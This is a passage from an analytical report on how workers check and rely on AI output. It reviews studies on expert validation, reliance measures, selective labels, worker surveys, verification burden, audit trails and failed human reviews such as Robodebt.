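A company can design better checks if it already knows which mistakes its tool makes. Gren and Dobslaw (2026), in *The Expert Validation Framework (EVF)*, propose a four-stage process in which subject experts, such as HR or finance staff, specify how an AI tool should behave and test whether it does. Software engineers support the experts but can't overrule them on what counts as a correct answer.

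In the specification stage, the experts define what the tool should do and where it must be careful. For example, they may decide that it must never give certain HR interpretations, even correct ones, without telling the employee to consult an HR expert. They then improve the documents the tool draws on. Gren and Dobslaw report that converting badly formatted Word files into clean, structured text made one HR tool substantially more accurate, but give no figure.

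In the validation stage, the AI proposes test cases and the experts add their own. For a tool that documents new patients, the AI might suggest a patient with several insurers or a child whose parents are divorced. The experts judge whether the tool's answers are factually correct, complete and suitably worded. Tools typically need three to five rounds of changes. After release, the experts monitor the tool and turn each problem they find into a new test case.

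This approach can reveal mistakes that automatic scores miss. Gren and Dobslaw describe a tool that answers questions about financial regulation. Its answers may seem sound but omit warnings that any practitioner would include. The approach also reveals disagreements between experts about company policy, which they have to settle before anyone can define the right answer.

A tool that passes the experts' tests after several rounds of changes may do so partly because the engineers adjusted it to those particular cases, so the company should estimate its error rate on new ones. If the supplier software made no mistakes on 60 new suppliers, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 5%. If it made none on 300, the limit would be about 1%. Test cases collected from past problems also include unusually hard ones, so the share that the tool passes is a poor estimate of its everyday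 accuracy.

Gren and Dobslaw base their advice on experience with early deployments, not on a comparison with tools that companies tested in other ways. They also acknowledge that few people have both the subject knowledge and the technical skill to maintain such tests.

Even a perfect estimate of the software's error rate would not show what the analyst does when a label is wrong. But the test results can improve the interface. For example, if the software often mislabels renamed firms in tests, the tool can display a warning on those firms' labels so that the analyst knows to check them.

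### Product managers with a research tool

Yun and colleagues built Yodeai, a tool that uses GPT-4 to analyse collections of documents, and watched 16 product managers use it. The managers pretended to work for the software company Notion. In 25 minutes, they used Yodeai to explore 12 interview transcripts and 132 critical app reviews, proposed six improvements to Notion's product and chose the best three.

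Yodeai shows sources when it answers a question. Twelve of the 16 participants agreed that the sources increased their trust, and the other four were neutral. Higher trust is a benefit only if the answers are trustworthy. Some participants also compared the interviews with the reviews or read the original text. The study does not show how well they checked, because it did not measure whether they caught errors, and there was no correct list of three improvements to compare theirs against.

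Users can also catch only some kinds of mistake by checking the sources. To answer a question, Yodeai retrieves the five passages that best match it and passes them to the language model. A product manager can read those passages to check whether they support the answer, but she can't tell from them whether many other reviews contradict it.

One participant described having to trust a spreadsheet of user complaints without knowing where the data came from or how anyone had analysed them. A source link in the original tool does little for a colleague who receives only the conclusions.

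### Designers who must beat a score

In *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI*, Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 graphic designers at an online advertising company. The company's software scores advertisements by their predicted performance. Designers have to use it, and they normally revise each design until it scores higher than the project's best current advertisement. They complete about nine designs a day, usually without review by another designer.

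Their reliance depended only partly on trust. One designer had come to doubt that higher scores meant better results, but still made sure each design passed because that was the rule. Another accepted any passing score because there was no time to do more. Ten of the 12 were unhappy about the time they spent on small adjustments to reach the required score, and one admitted using "non-essential strategies" to pass when time was short.

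The score saved time when designers could not decide between options. It also gave them an easy answer to questions about their choices. One designer said that "Because it has a winning score" was enough when the sales team asked why an image had been used. Some designers worried that this would leave them less able to explain their own work.

These interviews can't show whether the designers relied on the score appropriately. The company could find out by measuring how often people click on each advertisement, but designs with low scores usually don't run, so nobody learns how many would have done well. Running a small random sample of them would let the company estimate this.

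Most of the researchers work for the company that develops the software, and a manager selected the participants, so designers may have held back some criticism. This makes the complaints they made more credible.

### A chat interface against a dashboard

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* compares a chatbot with a dashboard of charts and filters, both presenting the same simulated factory data. In the experiment, 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries each used one of the two interfaces to complete three tasks of increasing difficulty. A partly random procedure assigned managers to an interface while keeping the two groups similar in data skills and experience.

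| Task | Accuracy with chat | Accuracy with dashboard | Time with chat | Time with dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93% | 86% | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Medium | 87% | 83% | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Hardest | 47% | 50% | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

Overall accuracy did not differ measurably (75.6% with the chatbot and 73.0% with the dashboard). The chatbot was clearly faster only on the easiest task. Managers found the chatbot less mentally demanding, but this advantage shrank as the tasks became harder. According to the paper's discussion, the advantage disappeared, but the results still show a measurable difference on the hardest task. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the chatbot's higher accuracy on the easiest task could be due to chance.

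Because everyone did the tasks in the same order, the experiment can't fully separate the effects of difficulty and practice. Dashboard users may have caught up partly because they had learned where to find things. Another 100 people entered the main study but dropped out, failed attention checks or were excluded for other reasons, so the remaining participants were probably more careful than most.

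The accuracy figures don't isolate over-reliance. A manager who gave a wrong answer after using the chatbot may have accepted a mistake by the chatbot or misread a correct reply. The study measured reliance only through managers' stated intentions. Managers were about equally willing to act on information from either interface alone. Those with the chatbot were more willing to act after verifying the information with another analytical tool, but the study didn't measure whether they would do so at work.

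### What these studies measured

Claesson and Friberg add eleven guidelines for professional users of AI question-answering tools. They drew on usage logs, interviews and a survey at a company that analyses cybersecurity threats, and expert panels then reviewed the guidelines. As with Microsoft's cards, the experts' approval shows that the advice is plausible but does not show that it reduces errors.

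The table separates these kinds of evidence.

| Work | Method | Main outcome | Evidence on how users handle wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's 2019 guidelines | Review by designers and experts | Clarity and relevance | None |
| Claesson and Friberg | Logs, survey, interviews, expert panels | Users' problems and needs | None |
| Gren and Dobslaw | Experience with deployments | A procedure for testing tools | None |
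| Yun and colleagues | Observed sessions, interviews, survey | Ways of working, stated trust | Participants' own accounts |
| Ogawa and colleagues | Interviews | Designers' views of the score | Participants' own accounts |
| *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* | Experiment with managers | Accuracy, time, workload, intended reliance | Indirect, through accuracy |
| Kim and colleagues | Controlled experiment | Reliance on right and wrong answers | Direct |

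The only direct evidence comes from the experiment that had neither a workplace setting nor a workplace task. The interviews and observations are still valuable because they can reveal problems that a company must notice before it can test solutions. They showed that designers were spending their time on adjustments they considered pointless, which no experiment on source links would have revealed.

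User satisfaction is a risky substitute for measuring errors. In the meal experiment, participants who liked and trusted the AI more performed worse when it was wrong. A team that picks whichever of two interfaces users prefer may therefore pick the one that leads to more over-reliance.

### Workload, roles and incentives

Some researchers think improving the interface misses the main problem. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, argues that research on human-centred AI mostly neglects how organisations divide work, assign roles and coordinate people. Management can issue rules for using an AI tool, but employees follow them only as far as the rules fit their everyday habits. Herrmann wants to keep "the organization in the loop", for example by having specialists interpret the AI's output together and improve the rules for using it.

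The supplier analyst's situation shows why this might matter more than what is on the screen. If she has two hours to review her last 40 labels, she has three minutes for each, but a proper check takes six. If her manager counts completed reviews, the easiest way to meet the target is to accept labels without reading the files. And if only she knows that the software mislabels renamed firms, her colleagues will keep accepting those labels. Adding a link to a source does not change the target or what her colleagues know.

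The interviews by Ogawa and colleagues support this view, since designers gave the rule and the lack of time as reasons for accepting a passing score. But people can be wrong about why they act as they do. Herrmann derives ten patterns of AI use from two case studies and illustrates them with predictive maintenance, in which AI helps predict when machines will need repair. He presents the patterns as possible variations, not best practices, so they do not show how much a change in workload or roles would reduce errors.

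Microsoft's guide attributes more of the problem to design, stating that people typically accept wrong output because the system makes errors hard to spot. This explanation is most convincing where people checked and still failed. In the coding-agent experiment, participants nearly always did some extra check but still failed to fix most of the silent defects. More time would not necessarily have helped those who ran the wrong kind of check. Incentives also have limits, since paying for accuracy helped only a little in the film experiments.

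Interface and workload are also hard to separate, because the interface's design affects how much work a check takes. If links to the exact line cut the analyst's check from six minutes to three, she can properly review all 40 labels in two hours. But if her manager responds by raising the target to 80, she will be as rushed as before. At the advertising company, the rule is practically part of the interface, since the screen shows the score to beat next to each new design.

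A company could test both explanations together by randomly assigning analysts to four groups, with or without links and with either 20 or 40 labels to review in an afternoon. If the links raised the catch rate only among analysts with 20 labels, the company would also have to reduce the workload to benefit from them. If they helped equally at both workloads, they would be worth adding without other changes. None of the workplace studies above varied workload or incentives, so they can't show which matters more. Halving the number of labels per analyst roughly doubles the labour cost of review, whereas the links are mostly a one-time cost. Links may therefore be the better first step even if their effect is smaller.

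## Logs and surveys from tools in use at work

The manufacturer can learn about how its analysts use the supplier software without running an experiment. The software probably logs their decisions, and the manufacturer can survey them about their habits. Both sources describe work done under real deadlines and with real consequences. But the log omits anything analysts do outside the software, and their survey answers depend on what they remember and are willing to admit.

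### What a log contains

| Entry in the log | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown | What the analyst could have seen, and when | Whether she read it |
| Accepted | Her decision matched the suggestion | Whether she would have decided the same without it |
| Edited | How much she changed | Whether she changed the part that was wrong |
| Overridden | She chose something else | Whether she was right, and why she did it |
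| Time taken | The longest she can have spent on the case in the software | What she did in that time |

Logged review times are most useful when they are very short, because four seconds is not enough to read a supplier's accounts. The size of an edit can be misleading, because correcting one digit in a delivery date may matter more than rewriting a paragraph.

An analyst may override the software even when she thinks it is right. For example, she may agree that a supplier is safe but arrange a second source because the part is critical. Asking analysts for their reasons would distinguish these overrides from disagreements, but the extra work might also discourage overrides, as it seemed to in the emissions experiment.

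### Hotline workers and a faulty score

Logs are more informative when something changes what people see without changing the cases. This happened at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical model that scores each report from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home is 18 or higher, the screen shows "mandatory screen-in", and workers need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

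A technical fault then filled some of the model's inputs with zeros, so some of the scores on the screen were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with workers' decisions on 11,802 reports. They left out reports that the law requires the county to investigate and those about families already under investigation.

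Workers investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the model was introduced, but they chose them differently. Among reports whose recalculated scores qualified for the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Workers investigated 66% of all reports that carried the mandatory label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They showed some ability to tell right labels from wrong ones, since they rejected 43% of the wrong labels and fewer than 34% of the right ones, but they still investigated most of the wrongly labeled reports.

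Workers did better when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. For reports that should have had the mandatory label, the investigation rate stayed about the same even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low.

This is encouraging, but workers may not have noticed the errors. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so a worker who ignored the score would also have investigated many of the high-risk reports. The log doesn't record workers' judgments before they saw the score, so it can't show whether they noticed the errors or ignored the score. Since decisions did change after the model was introduced, most workers probably combined the score with what they already knew.

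Calling a label "wrong" here means only that the model would not have given it without the fault. Even the recalculated score may be a poor guide to whether a particular child is in danger.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers benefited from having access to the original records and from having learned to make these decisions before the model existed. Newer staff may lack that experience. The data also end in 2017, and the tool showed only a number. A current AI system might give a fluent argument for its score, and students in the chatbot experiments gave in more often after a conversation than after a one-line hint.

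De-Arteaga and colleagues cite similar evidence from a study of courts in Maryland, where people had made mistakes in calculating recommended sentences. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly too lenient but discount those that were too harsh. In Kentucky, judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. An average override rate would hide both patterns, so anyone analysing a log should split overrides by direction and by the group affected.

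The hotline's rule allows another comparison, which does not depend on a fault. Reports with a removal score of 17 are probably much like those with a score of 18, but only those with a score of 18 carry the mandatory label. A jump in investigations between the two scores would measure the effect of the label and the supervisor's approval. Many workplace tools have similar cut-offs.

### When the outcome depends on the decision

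After an investigation, a social worker decides whether to open a case and provide services. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15 that workers chose to investigate, more than half of those whose displayed score was too low led to services, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that many decisions to investigate despite a moderate score were sound. Nobody visited the families whose reports the workers screened out, so there is no such figure for decisions not to investigate despite a high score.

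An organisation learns the outcome only for the option it chose, which researchers call the *selective labels problem*. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. The table shows 1,000 made-up applications where the software makes a recommendation and a loan officer decides.

| Software's recommendation | Officer approved | Of these, defaulted | Officer refused | Of these, would have defaulted |
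|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve (700) | 640 | 32 | 60 | Unknown |
| Refuse (300) | 50 | 10 | 250 | Unknown |

The officer accepted 32 wrong recommendations to approve and refused 60 applicants the software had recommended approving. Her catch rate for wrong recommendations to approve is zero if none of those 60 would have defaulted, and 60/92, or 65%, if all of them would have. Her log is consistent with any rate in that range.

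The second row is also misleading, because the 50 applicants she approved against the software's advice were presumably the most promising of the 300. Forty of them repaid their loans, so the software seems to have been wrong about 80% of the 50, but the other 250 may have been much worse risks.

The supplier analyst has a milder version of this problem. If she marks a supplier as risky and the manufacturer moves its orders elsewhere, that supplier no longer has any major deliveries it could miss.

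### Ways to recover the missing outcomes

The most direct remedy is to choose the other option in a random sample of cases. If the bank lends to a random 20 of the 60 applicants whom the officer refused against the software's advice, and six default, that suggests about 18 of the 60 would have defaulted, for a catch rate of 18/50, or 36%. But with only 20 loans, the true default rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 54%, and the bank bears the losses from any defaults. A hotline could investigate a random sample of the reports it screened out, but ignoring a random sample of alarming reports would be hard to justify.

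If a bank assigns applications to officers at random, it can also compare officers who differ in strictness. Suppose a strict officer approves 60 of every 100 applicants, and two of them default, while a lenient officer approves 80, and five default. The lenient officer's 20 extra approvals led to three extra defaults, so about 15% of the applicants whom only the strict officer would refuse are likely to default. This comparison costs nothing extra, but it assumes that the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, and it can't be used to estimate the default rate among applicants whom both refuse.

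*Random second review* works where a more careful person can establish the right answer, as with an invoice or a contract clause. For a forecast such as a loan default, the second reviewer can only give another opinion. The second reviewer should see neither the AI's suggestion nor the first reviewer's decision. Reviewing a larger share of overrides than of acceptances saves work, as long as the calculation corrects for the difference. The supplier analyst accepted 900 labels and rejected 100. Suppose a colleague rechecks all 100 rejections and a random 100 of the acceptances, and finds 40 justified rejections and 12 wrongly accepted labels. Each sampled acceptance represents nine, so the 12 errors represent 108. The analyst therefore caught an estimated 40/(40 + 108), or 27%, of the AI's wrong labels, and the estimate took 200 reviews instead of 1,000.

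Companies can also *withhold suggestions at random*. The software still labels every supplier, but for a tenth of them it hides the label until the analyst has decided. If analysts agree with 70% of the hidden labels and 90% of the visible ones, seeing the label raises agreement by 20 percentage points. This shows how analysts as a group decide without the label, which a normal log doesn't record, and nobody needs to know the correct answers. Some analysts will miss a useful warning, however, so a company might hide labels only for suppliers of less critical parts.

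A *staggered roll-out* gives the tool to different teams at different times, ideally in random order, so that teams with and without it can be compared in the same month. Allegheny County introduced its model everywhere at once, so any other change that month could have affected the comparison of decisions before and after. Comparing teams cannot show whether an individual override was correct, and it avoids selective labels only if it uses an outcome the organisation can observe for everyone, such as the number of production stoppages per team.

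### Estimating how much work people hand over

All these methods assume that the AI makes separate suggestions that a person accepts or rejects. A programmer working with a coding agent may instead exchange dozens of messages with it and mix its work with their own. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring reliance in such work by estimating how many steps the person saved.

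Software records a person's clicks, keystrokes and screenshots, and a language model groups them into steps such as "write a function" or "test the timer". For each step that involved AI, another model lists the steps an average person would have needed without AI. The score is the share of steps saved, calculated by comparing the number of steps the person took with the number needed without AI.

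Offloading Score = (*m* − *n*) / *m*

Suppose the analyst writes a supplier report in 30 steps, five of them with AI, and those five would have taken 20 steps by hand. Without AI, the report would have taken 25 + 20 = 45 steps. AI saved 15 steps, so the score is 15/45, or 33%.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested the score on 40 freelance developers who built small web applications with AI tools of their choice. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research suggests that time pressure makes people rely more on tools, so a good measure should be higher for the one-hour group.

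| Measure | One hour | Four hours | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading Score | 0.451 | 0.308 | 0.018 |
| Share of code from AI | 0.152 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
| Self-reported mental load | 3.63 | 3.56 | 0.881 |
| Share of steps that involved AI | 16.4% | 9.7% | 0.03 |

The developers in a hurry also reused the AI's output directly more often (25.6% of interactions compared with 11.9%) and rejected it less often (15.6% compared with 22.8%).

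The paper concludes that the score detects reliance better than existing measures. The last row of the table weakens that conclusion, because counting the steps that involved AI also separated the two groups. The paper reports this count but leaves it out of the comparison with existing measures. Unlike the score, the count does not require guessing what people would have done without AI.

The score depends heavily on the model's guess at how many human steps each AI-assisted step replaced. The published averages imply a guess of between five and eight. If the guess had been half as large, the one-hour group's score would have been about 0.25 instead of 0.45. People rated more than 85% of a sample of the hypothetical steps as at least moderately plausible, but a list of plausible steps can still be too long. The score is also based on an average person, so it may overstate what an expert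 saved.

A high score is not necessarily bad. To find out when it might be, Padmakumar and colleagues asked the developers ten questions about how their own programs worked. Across all participants, the correlation between the score and understanding was only −0.145, which could easily be due to chance. It strengthened to −0.44 after they set aside 11 people who had relied heavily on AI and still understood their programs. Removing the people who least fit a pattern will always make the pattern look stronger, so the higher figure is weak support for using a cut-off to identify over-reliance. Five of the 11 said they had used AI for features they could not have built alone, and they may have learned from it.

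The score's advantage over RAIR and the catch rate is that it can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. But an employer would have to record staff's screens and keystrokes to calculate it, and people who know they are being recorded may work differently.

### What workers say about checking

Surveys are much cheaper than recordings, and companies that sell AI products or services have sponsored many of them. Resume Now, a résumé-writing website, published the *AI Oversight Gap Report*. Workday, which sells personnel software, paid for a survey that Particle.news summarised in *Workday Survey Finds Rework Erases Nearly 40% of AI Time Savings*. Connext Global (2026), an outsourcing company, surveyed people who already used AI in their daily work. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used a panel recruited from randomly sampled addresses for *One in five US workers now delegates tasks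 to AI* (2026).

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Resume Now | Over 1,000 employed US adults | 35% rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it |
| Workday, via Particle.news | 3,200 employees of companies with revenue of $100 million or more | 77% of daily AI users review its work as carefully as human work |
| Connext Global | 1,000 US adults who use AI in their daily work | 4% rarely do follow-up work after using AI |
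| Epoch AI | 1,106 employed US adults | Workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits |

These results look contradictory mainly because the questions differ. "Follow-up work" includes editing, so someone who fixes the tone of an AI-written email without checking its facts would not be among the 4%. The 35% also seems to combine two habits. Allwork.Space reported that, in the same survey, 18% of workers trust the output as it is and 17% review it only in certain cases. Reviewing only the doubtful cases may be sensible if people can identify them.

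Vaguer survey questions produce more flattering answers. O'Bannon (2026), in *Workplace Trust in AI*, reports that 97% of workers put human judgement first. A worker could truthfully say this without ever checking an AI-written figure. At the other extreme, *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* (Cawley, 2026), an October article on the technology site TechRadar, has a headline claiming that barely any workers verify what AI tells them. The surveys in the table don't support that. If 35% of workers say they rarely or only occasionally review AI output, most say they review it more often.

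Epoch AI's survey has the best sample of these, but its question was about editing. Workers said they used only 6% of outputs unchanged. An edit, like a log entry, does not show whether anyone checked the output properly.

A 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues at Microsoft Research asked 319 knowledge workers about particular occasions when they had used AI at work, rather than their general habits, and collected 936 examples. According to Atlassian, a software company, the main result was that people with the most confidence in the AI put the least effort into checking its output, while those with the most confidence in their own judgement put in the most.

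That fits the finding on trust in the meal experiment, but the survey can't show that confidence causes people to check less. People may feel confident in the AI mainly on easy tasks, where a quick look is enough. The survey also measured how much effort people thought they had put in, not whether they caught errors.

### The verification burden

Participants in Lee and colleagues' study also said that their critical thinking was shifting from producing work to verifying it. Karen Feigh, an engineer at Georgia Tech who studies decision-support systems, discusses the *verification burden* of this shift in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), republished by the Kansas Press Association. This burden is the time and mental effort people spend deciding whether AI output is accurate and suitable.

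Feigh divides this burden into three parts. Knowing when to stop checking is hard because the reviewer does not know whether there is an error or what it would look like. Finding an error adds time because the reviewer then has to correct it and check again. Checking is also discouraging when it mostly finds nothing wrong. This last part suggests that the burden may feel heavier as the software improves, even if each check takes no longer.

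Estimates of how much time workers spend checking and correcting AI output vary. In a survey by Glean, which sells AI software to companies, workers spent an average of 6.4 hours a week on what the company calls "botsitting". The Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work*, apparently describing the same survey, adds that AI saves these workers about 11 hours a week. Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week* reports a lower figure from a survey by the automation company Zapier. In Workday's survey, 85% of employees said AI saved them one to seven hours a week, but nearly 40% of the time saved went to correcting, rewriting and verifying its output.

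Only part of this time goes to verification. Glean's definition also includes giving the AI missing context and rerunning prompts, which are closer to doing the work than to checking it. The sponsors also have an interest in the results. For example, Zapier's report recommends tools for coordinating AI, which Zapier sells.

Another October article by Cawley is titled *Workers are spending more time correcting AI-generated content than doing actual work* (2026). Taken literally, that would mean workers spend more than 20 hours of a 40-hour week correcting AI-generated content, at least three times what Glean or Zapier found.

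Averages can also mislead because a few people account for much of the total. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 US adults, found that 45% of workers use AI for work at least monthly. It also found that 9% of workers save eight or more hours a week and account for over half of all the hours saved. Only about one AI user in five saves that much, so Glean's average of 11 hours looks too high for ordinary users. Glean may have surveyed unusually heavy users.

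People who never used the AI sometimes have to check its output. 404 Media's *AI ‘Workslop’ Is Killing Productivity and Making Workers Miserable* describes a survey of 1,150 workers by Stanford researchers and a consulting firm. The survey was about AI-generated work that looks good but has too little substance to be useful, so colleagues have to fix it. The sender's log would show a quick task and an accepted draft, but not the extra hour the recipient spent.

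Training might reduce the burden. *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, an article in The Conversation, describes research that links AI training to more critical use and fewer errors. In Zapier's survey, workers without training were six times more likely than trained workers to say AI had made them less productive. Neither result shows that training was the cause, because companies that train their staff may also choose better tools. One of the researchers behind the first result holds a position funded by a partnership with the accounting firm KPMG.

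### Where surveys and recordings differ

Surveys and recordings both show that people keep much of what AI produces but also spend effort correcting or discarding some of it. In Epoch AI's survey, workers said they heavily reworked or redid only 5% of outputs, while developers in the recordings rejected the AI's contribution in 16% to 23% of interactions. Some of this gap comes from how rejections are counted. A person who discards three drafts and keeps the fourth may remember one output with minor edits, but a recording would include all three rejections.

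Logs and surveys also differ on effort. The developers with one hour relied more on AI by the recorded measures, yet reported almost the same mental load as those with four. Kemp's (2026) Gallup report, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, similarly found that most frequent users notice no change in mental effort, although they spend less time searching and writing. Extra checking may have replaced some of the effort of writing, and a question about total effort would not detect that shift.

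The clearest disagreement is about time. Feigh cites a randomised trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. The tools dated from early 2025 and are now far out of date, so the 19% is no guide to current ones. The developers' misjudgement matters more here, because most surveys of time savings rely on the same kind of estimate. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), for example, workers estimated how many more hours they would have needed without AI, and 31% answered one to two. In Epoch AI's survey, however, workers reported that about one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before.

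People may also overstate how much they check because they know they should. The manufacturer could test this by asking analysts what they checked in a case from that morning, such as whether they opened the supplier's accounts, and comparing their answers with the log. If the answers mostly matched the log, the manufacturer could put more trust in what analysts report about checks that the software never records, such as a phone call to the supplier.

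## Audit trails and the rules on human oversight

The manufacturer may have to explain a decision to an outsider, such as an insurer who asks why nobody arranged a backup supplier for one that failed. This requires *auditability*, the ability to reconstruct what the software suggested, what the analyst saw and did, and why. A record that makes this possible is an *audit trail*. The analyst needs *transparency*, which means seeing the grounds for a label while she can still reject it.

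A tool can provide evidence for the analyst to check without keeping a lasting record for the auditor, or keep the record without showing the analyst any evidence. If the software links a "risky" label to a news page, the analyst can read the page, but the publisher may have changed or deleted it by the time an auditor follows the link a year later. Or the software might store every number in its calculation in a file that the analyst never sees. The auditor could then reproduce the label exactly, although the analyst had nothing to check it against.

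### What a record has to contain

An ordinary log of suggestions and decisions supports few measures of reliance or validation. The table lists what a fuller record needs.

| Field | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model version | Error rates and catch rates mix different versions of the software |
| Input, as it stood that day | Nobody can estimate the rational benchmark or discrimination loss |
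| Suggestion and confidence, as displayed | No measure of reliance works |
| Person's first answer, where the tool asks for one | No switch fraction, reliance level, RAIR or RSR |
| Evidence opened | A checked acceptance looks the same as an unchecked one |
| Start and end times | Nobody can calculate the time spent per caught error |
| Final decision | No measure of reliance works |
| Reason | A lucky rejection looks the same as a skilled one |
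| Later outcome | No catch rate, false rejection rate, RAIR or RSR |

Suppose the analyst's rejections fall from 100 to 50 per 1,000 labels. If the log omits the model version, her manager can't tell whether she is checking less carefully or an update has halved the software's errors.

The record should contain the suggestion as it appeared on the screen, because recalculating it later may give a different result. At the child-welfare hotline, researchers could study how workers handled faulty scores because they had both the displayed scores and the corrected ones.

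The outcome is the hardest field to fill because someone has to add it to the right record a year later, and for some decisions the outcome is never known.

### An audit of AI agents at an X-ray laboratory

Some fields in an audit trail are almost impossible to fill in afterwards. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) cites two relevant studies. In one, Kalinin and colleagues tried to reconstruct decisions from microscope records and could not fully recover the reasons. In the other, Luo and colleagues found that failures by AI scientist systems were often hard to detect from the finished paper, but that auditors with the full record and the code were much better at detecting them.

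Luthra and colleagues therefore saved every message in their own experiments. One scientist directed a team of AI agents through three sessions of X-ray measurements on nanoparticle films, totalling more than 50 hours of active work. A lead agent passed tasks to specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose the next point to measure and reported the results. Afterwards, an AI model went through the transcripts to identify who had introduced each error, who first caught it and who fixed it.

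The table adds up the 392 corrections from the three sessions.

| | Errors introduced | Errors first caught |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 | 57 |
| Lead agent | 190 | 176 |
| Specialist agents | 145 | 159 |
| Not identified | 36 | – |

The lead agent made the most errors and also caught the most, including many of its own. In each session, between 59% and 68% of corrections involved at least two participants. The scientist made 20% of the catches in the first session, 9% in the second and 18% in the third, and reported only one fix in all three.

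The scientist often caught errors by noticing that a chart looked wrong. In one case, the minimum distance between measurements was set to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist then saw on a map that the points were still 0.05 mm apart, and a specialist agent corrected the program. A log containing only the confirmation would have shown a successful check.

The scientist made 57 catches, 15% of the total. This is not a catch rate, because the table omits errors that nobody noticed. The record would look the same whether the team had overlooked five errors or 500. To estimate a catch rate, the researchers would have had to seed errors or have someone recheck a sample of the work.

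The audit also contains errors. Human annotators checked samples of its accounts of who did what and confirmed 62% to 86% of them. Two AI models from another company confirmed 79% to 94%. When Luthra and colleagues kept only the accounts that both models confirmed, the share of corrections involving several participants hardly changed (58% to 70%). The totals are therefore more reliable than any single attribution, although they come from one scientist at one laboratory.

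### When the record is about an employee

An audit of this quality would be a poor basis for disciplining someone, because human annotators did not confirm between one in seven and almost two in five of its accounts. Small samples add to the problem. If one analyst catches 5 of 20 wrong labels and a colleague catches 9, the difference could easily be luck.

A record detailed enough to measure validation also shows how long an analyst spent on each page and when she took a break. In lending or medicine, it also contains applicants' or patients' data. An employer can reduce the intrusion by replacing names with codes, reporting results only for teams, and recording which evidence people open for only a random sample of cases. But each analyst must keep the same code throughout, or nobody can tell whether one person misses most of the errors or everyone misses a few.

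Monitoring can also change the behaviour it records. If a manager counts opened files, the analyst can open every file without reading any. If the manager examines only the analyst's rejections, accepting everything becomes her safest choice.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (TechDispatch, 2025). The paper warns that people can use their power to override a system only if they don't fear consequences from their employer. It also describes how organisations blame the operator for failures that began with poor training, bad procedures or too many alerts.

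But a detailed record can protect the analyst from such blame. If it shows that she had three minutes per label and no access to the supplier's accounts, her employer will find it harder to put the missed error down to carelessness.

### Reviews that let errors through

Between 2016 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, now known as Robodebt, to find people who had supposedly received too much welfare. The system, a data-matching program rather than modern AI, compared tax records with the income people had reported and sent out debt notices. According to TechDispatch, employees were responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because their targets rewarded the number of notices issued. An employee's name beside each notice would have looked like evidence of human oversight even when no proper review had taken place.

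In Poland, employment offices used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A low override rate in those offices would therefore have been poor evidence of how often the algorithm was right.

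A more recent case involved generative AI. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government. The report cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. A university researcher noticed the errors after Deloitte had delivered the report and a government department had accepted and published it. Looking up the references would have exposed the problem, as it would have for the lawyers who cited invented cases.

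All three cases show that a signature or an approval is weak evidence that anyone checked. They became known because the review failed, so they can't show how often reviews fail.

TechDispatch also cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure can't show how much the officers relied on the system without a record of their judgments before they saw its recommendations.

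### Are written reasons evidence of independent judgement?

Many organisations ask reviewers to explain their decisions in writing, and there is a good case for this. An auditor can check a specific reason. If the analyst writes that the accounts filed in March show unpaid tax, the auditor can look at those accounts. A vague reason can be a warning sign. Having to justify every decision also helped the students in the essay experiment judge AI suggestions better.

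However, an analyst's convincing reason may have come from the AI. In the farming-cooperative trial, analysts repeated the agent's arguments and mostly didn't mention the agent in their explanations. A language model can also write a detailed justification in seconds, so detail no longer shows that a person put in much effort. An analyst might even sincerely regard the AI's argument as her own after reading it.

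Written reasons are therefore better evidence that a decision is defensible than that the analyst reached it independently. An answer she records before seeing the AI's suggestion is much stronger evidence of independence.

Reasons are more useful when an auditor can compare them with the rest of the record. If the analyst's reason cites accounts she never opened, she probably took the reason from the AI or a colleague. If she opened the accounts and cites a fact the software did not mention, that is fairly strong evidence that she used her own judgement.

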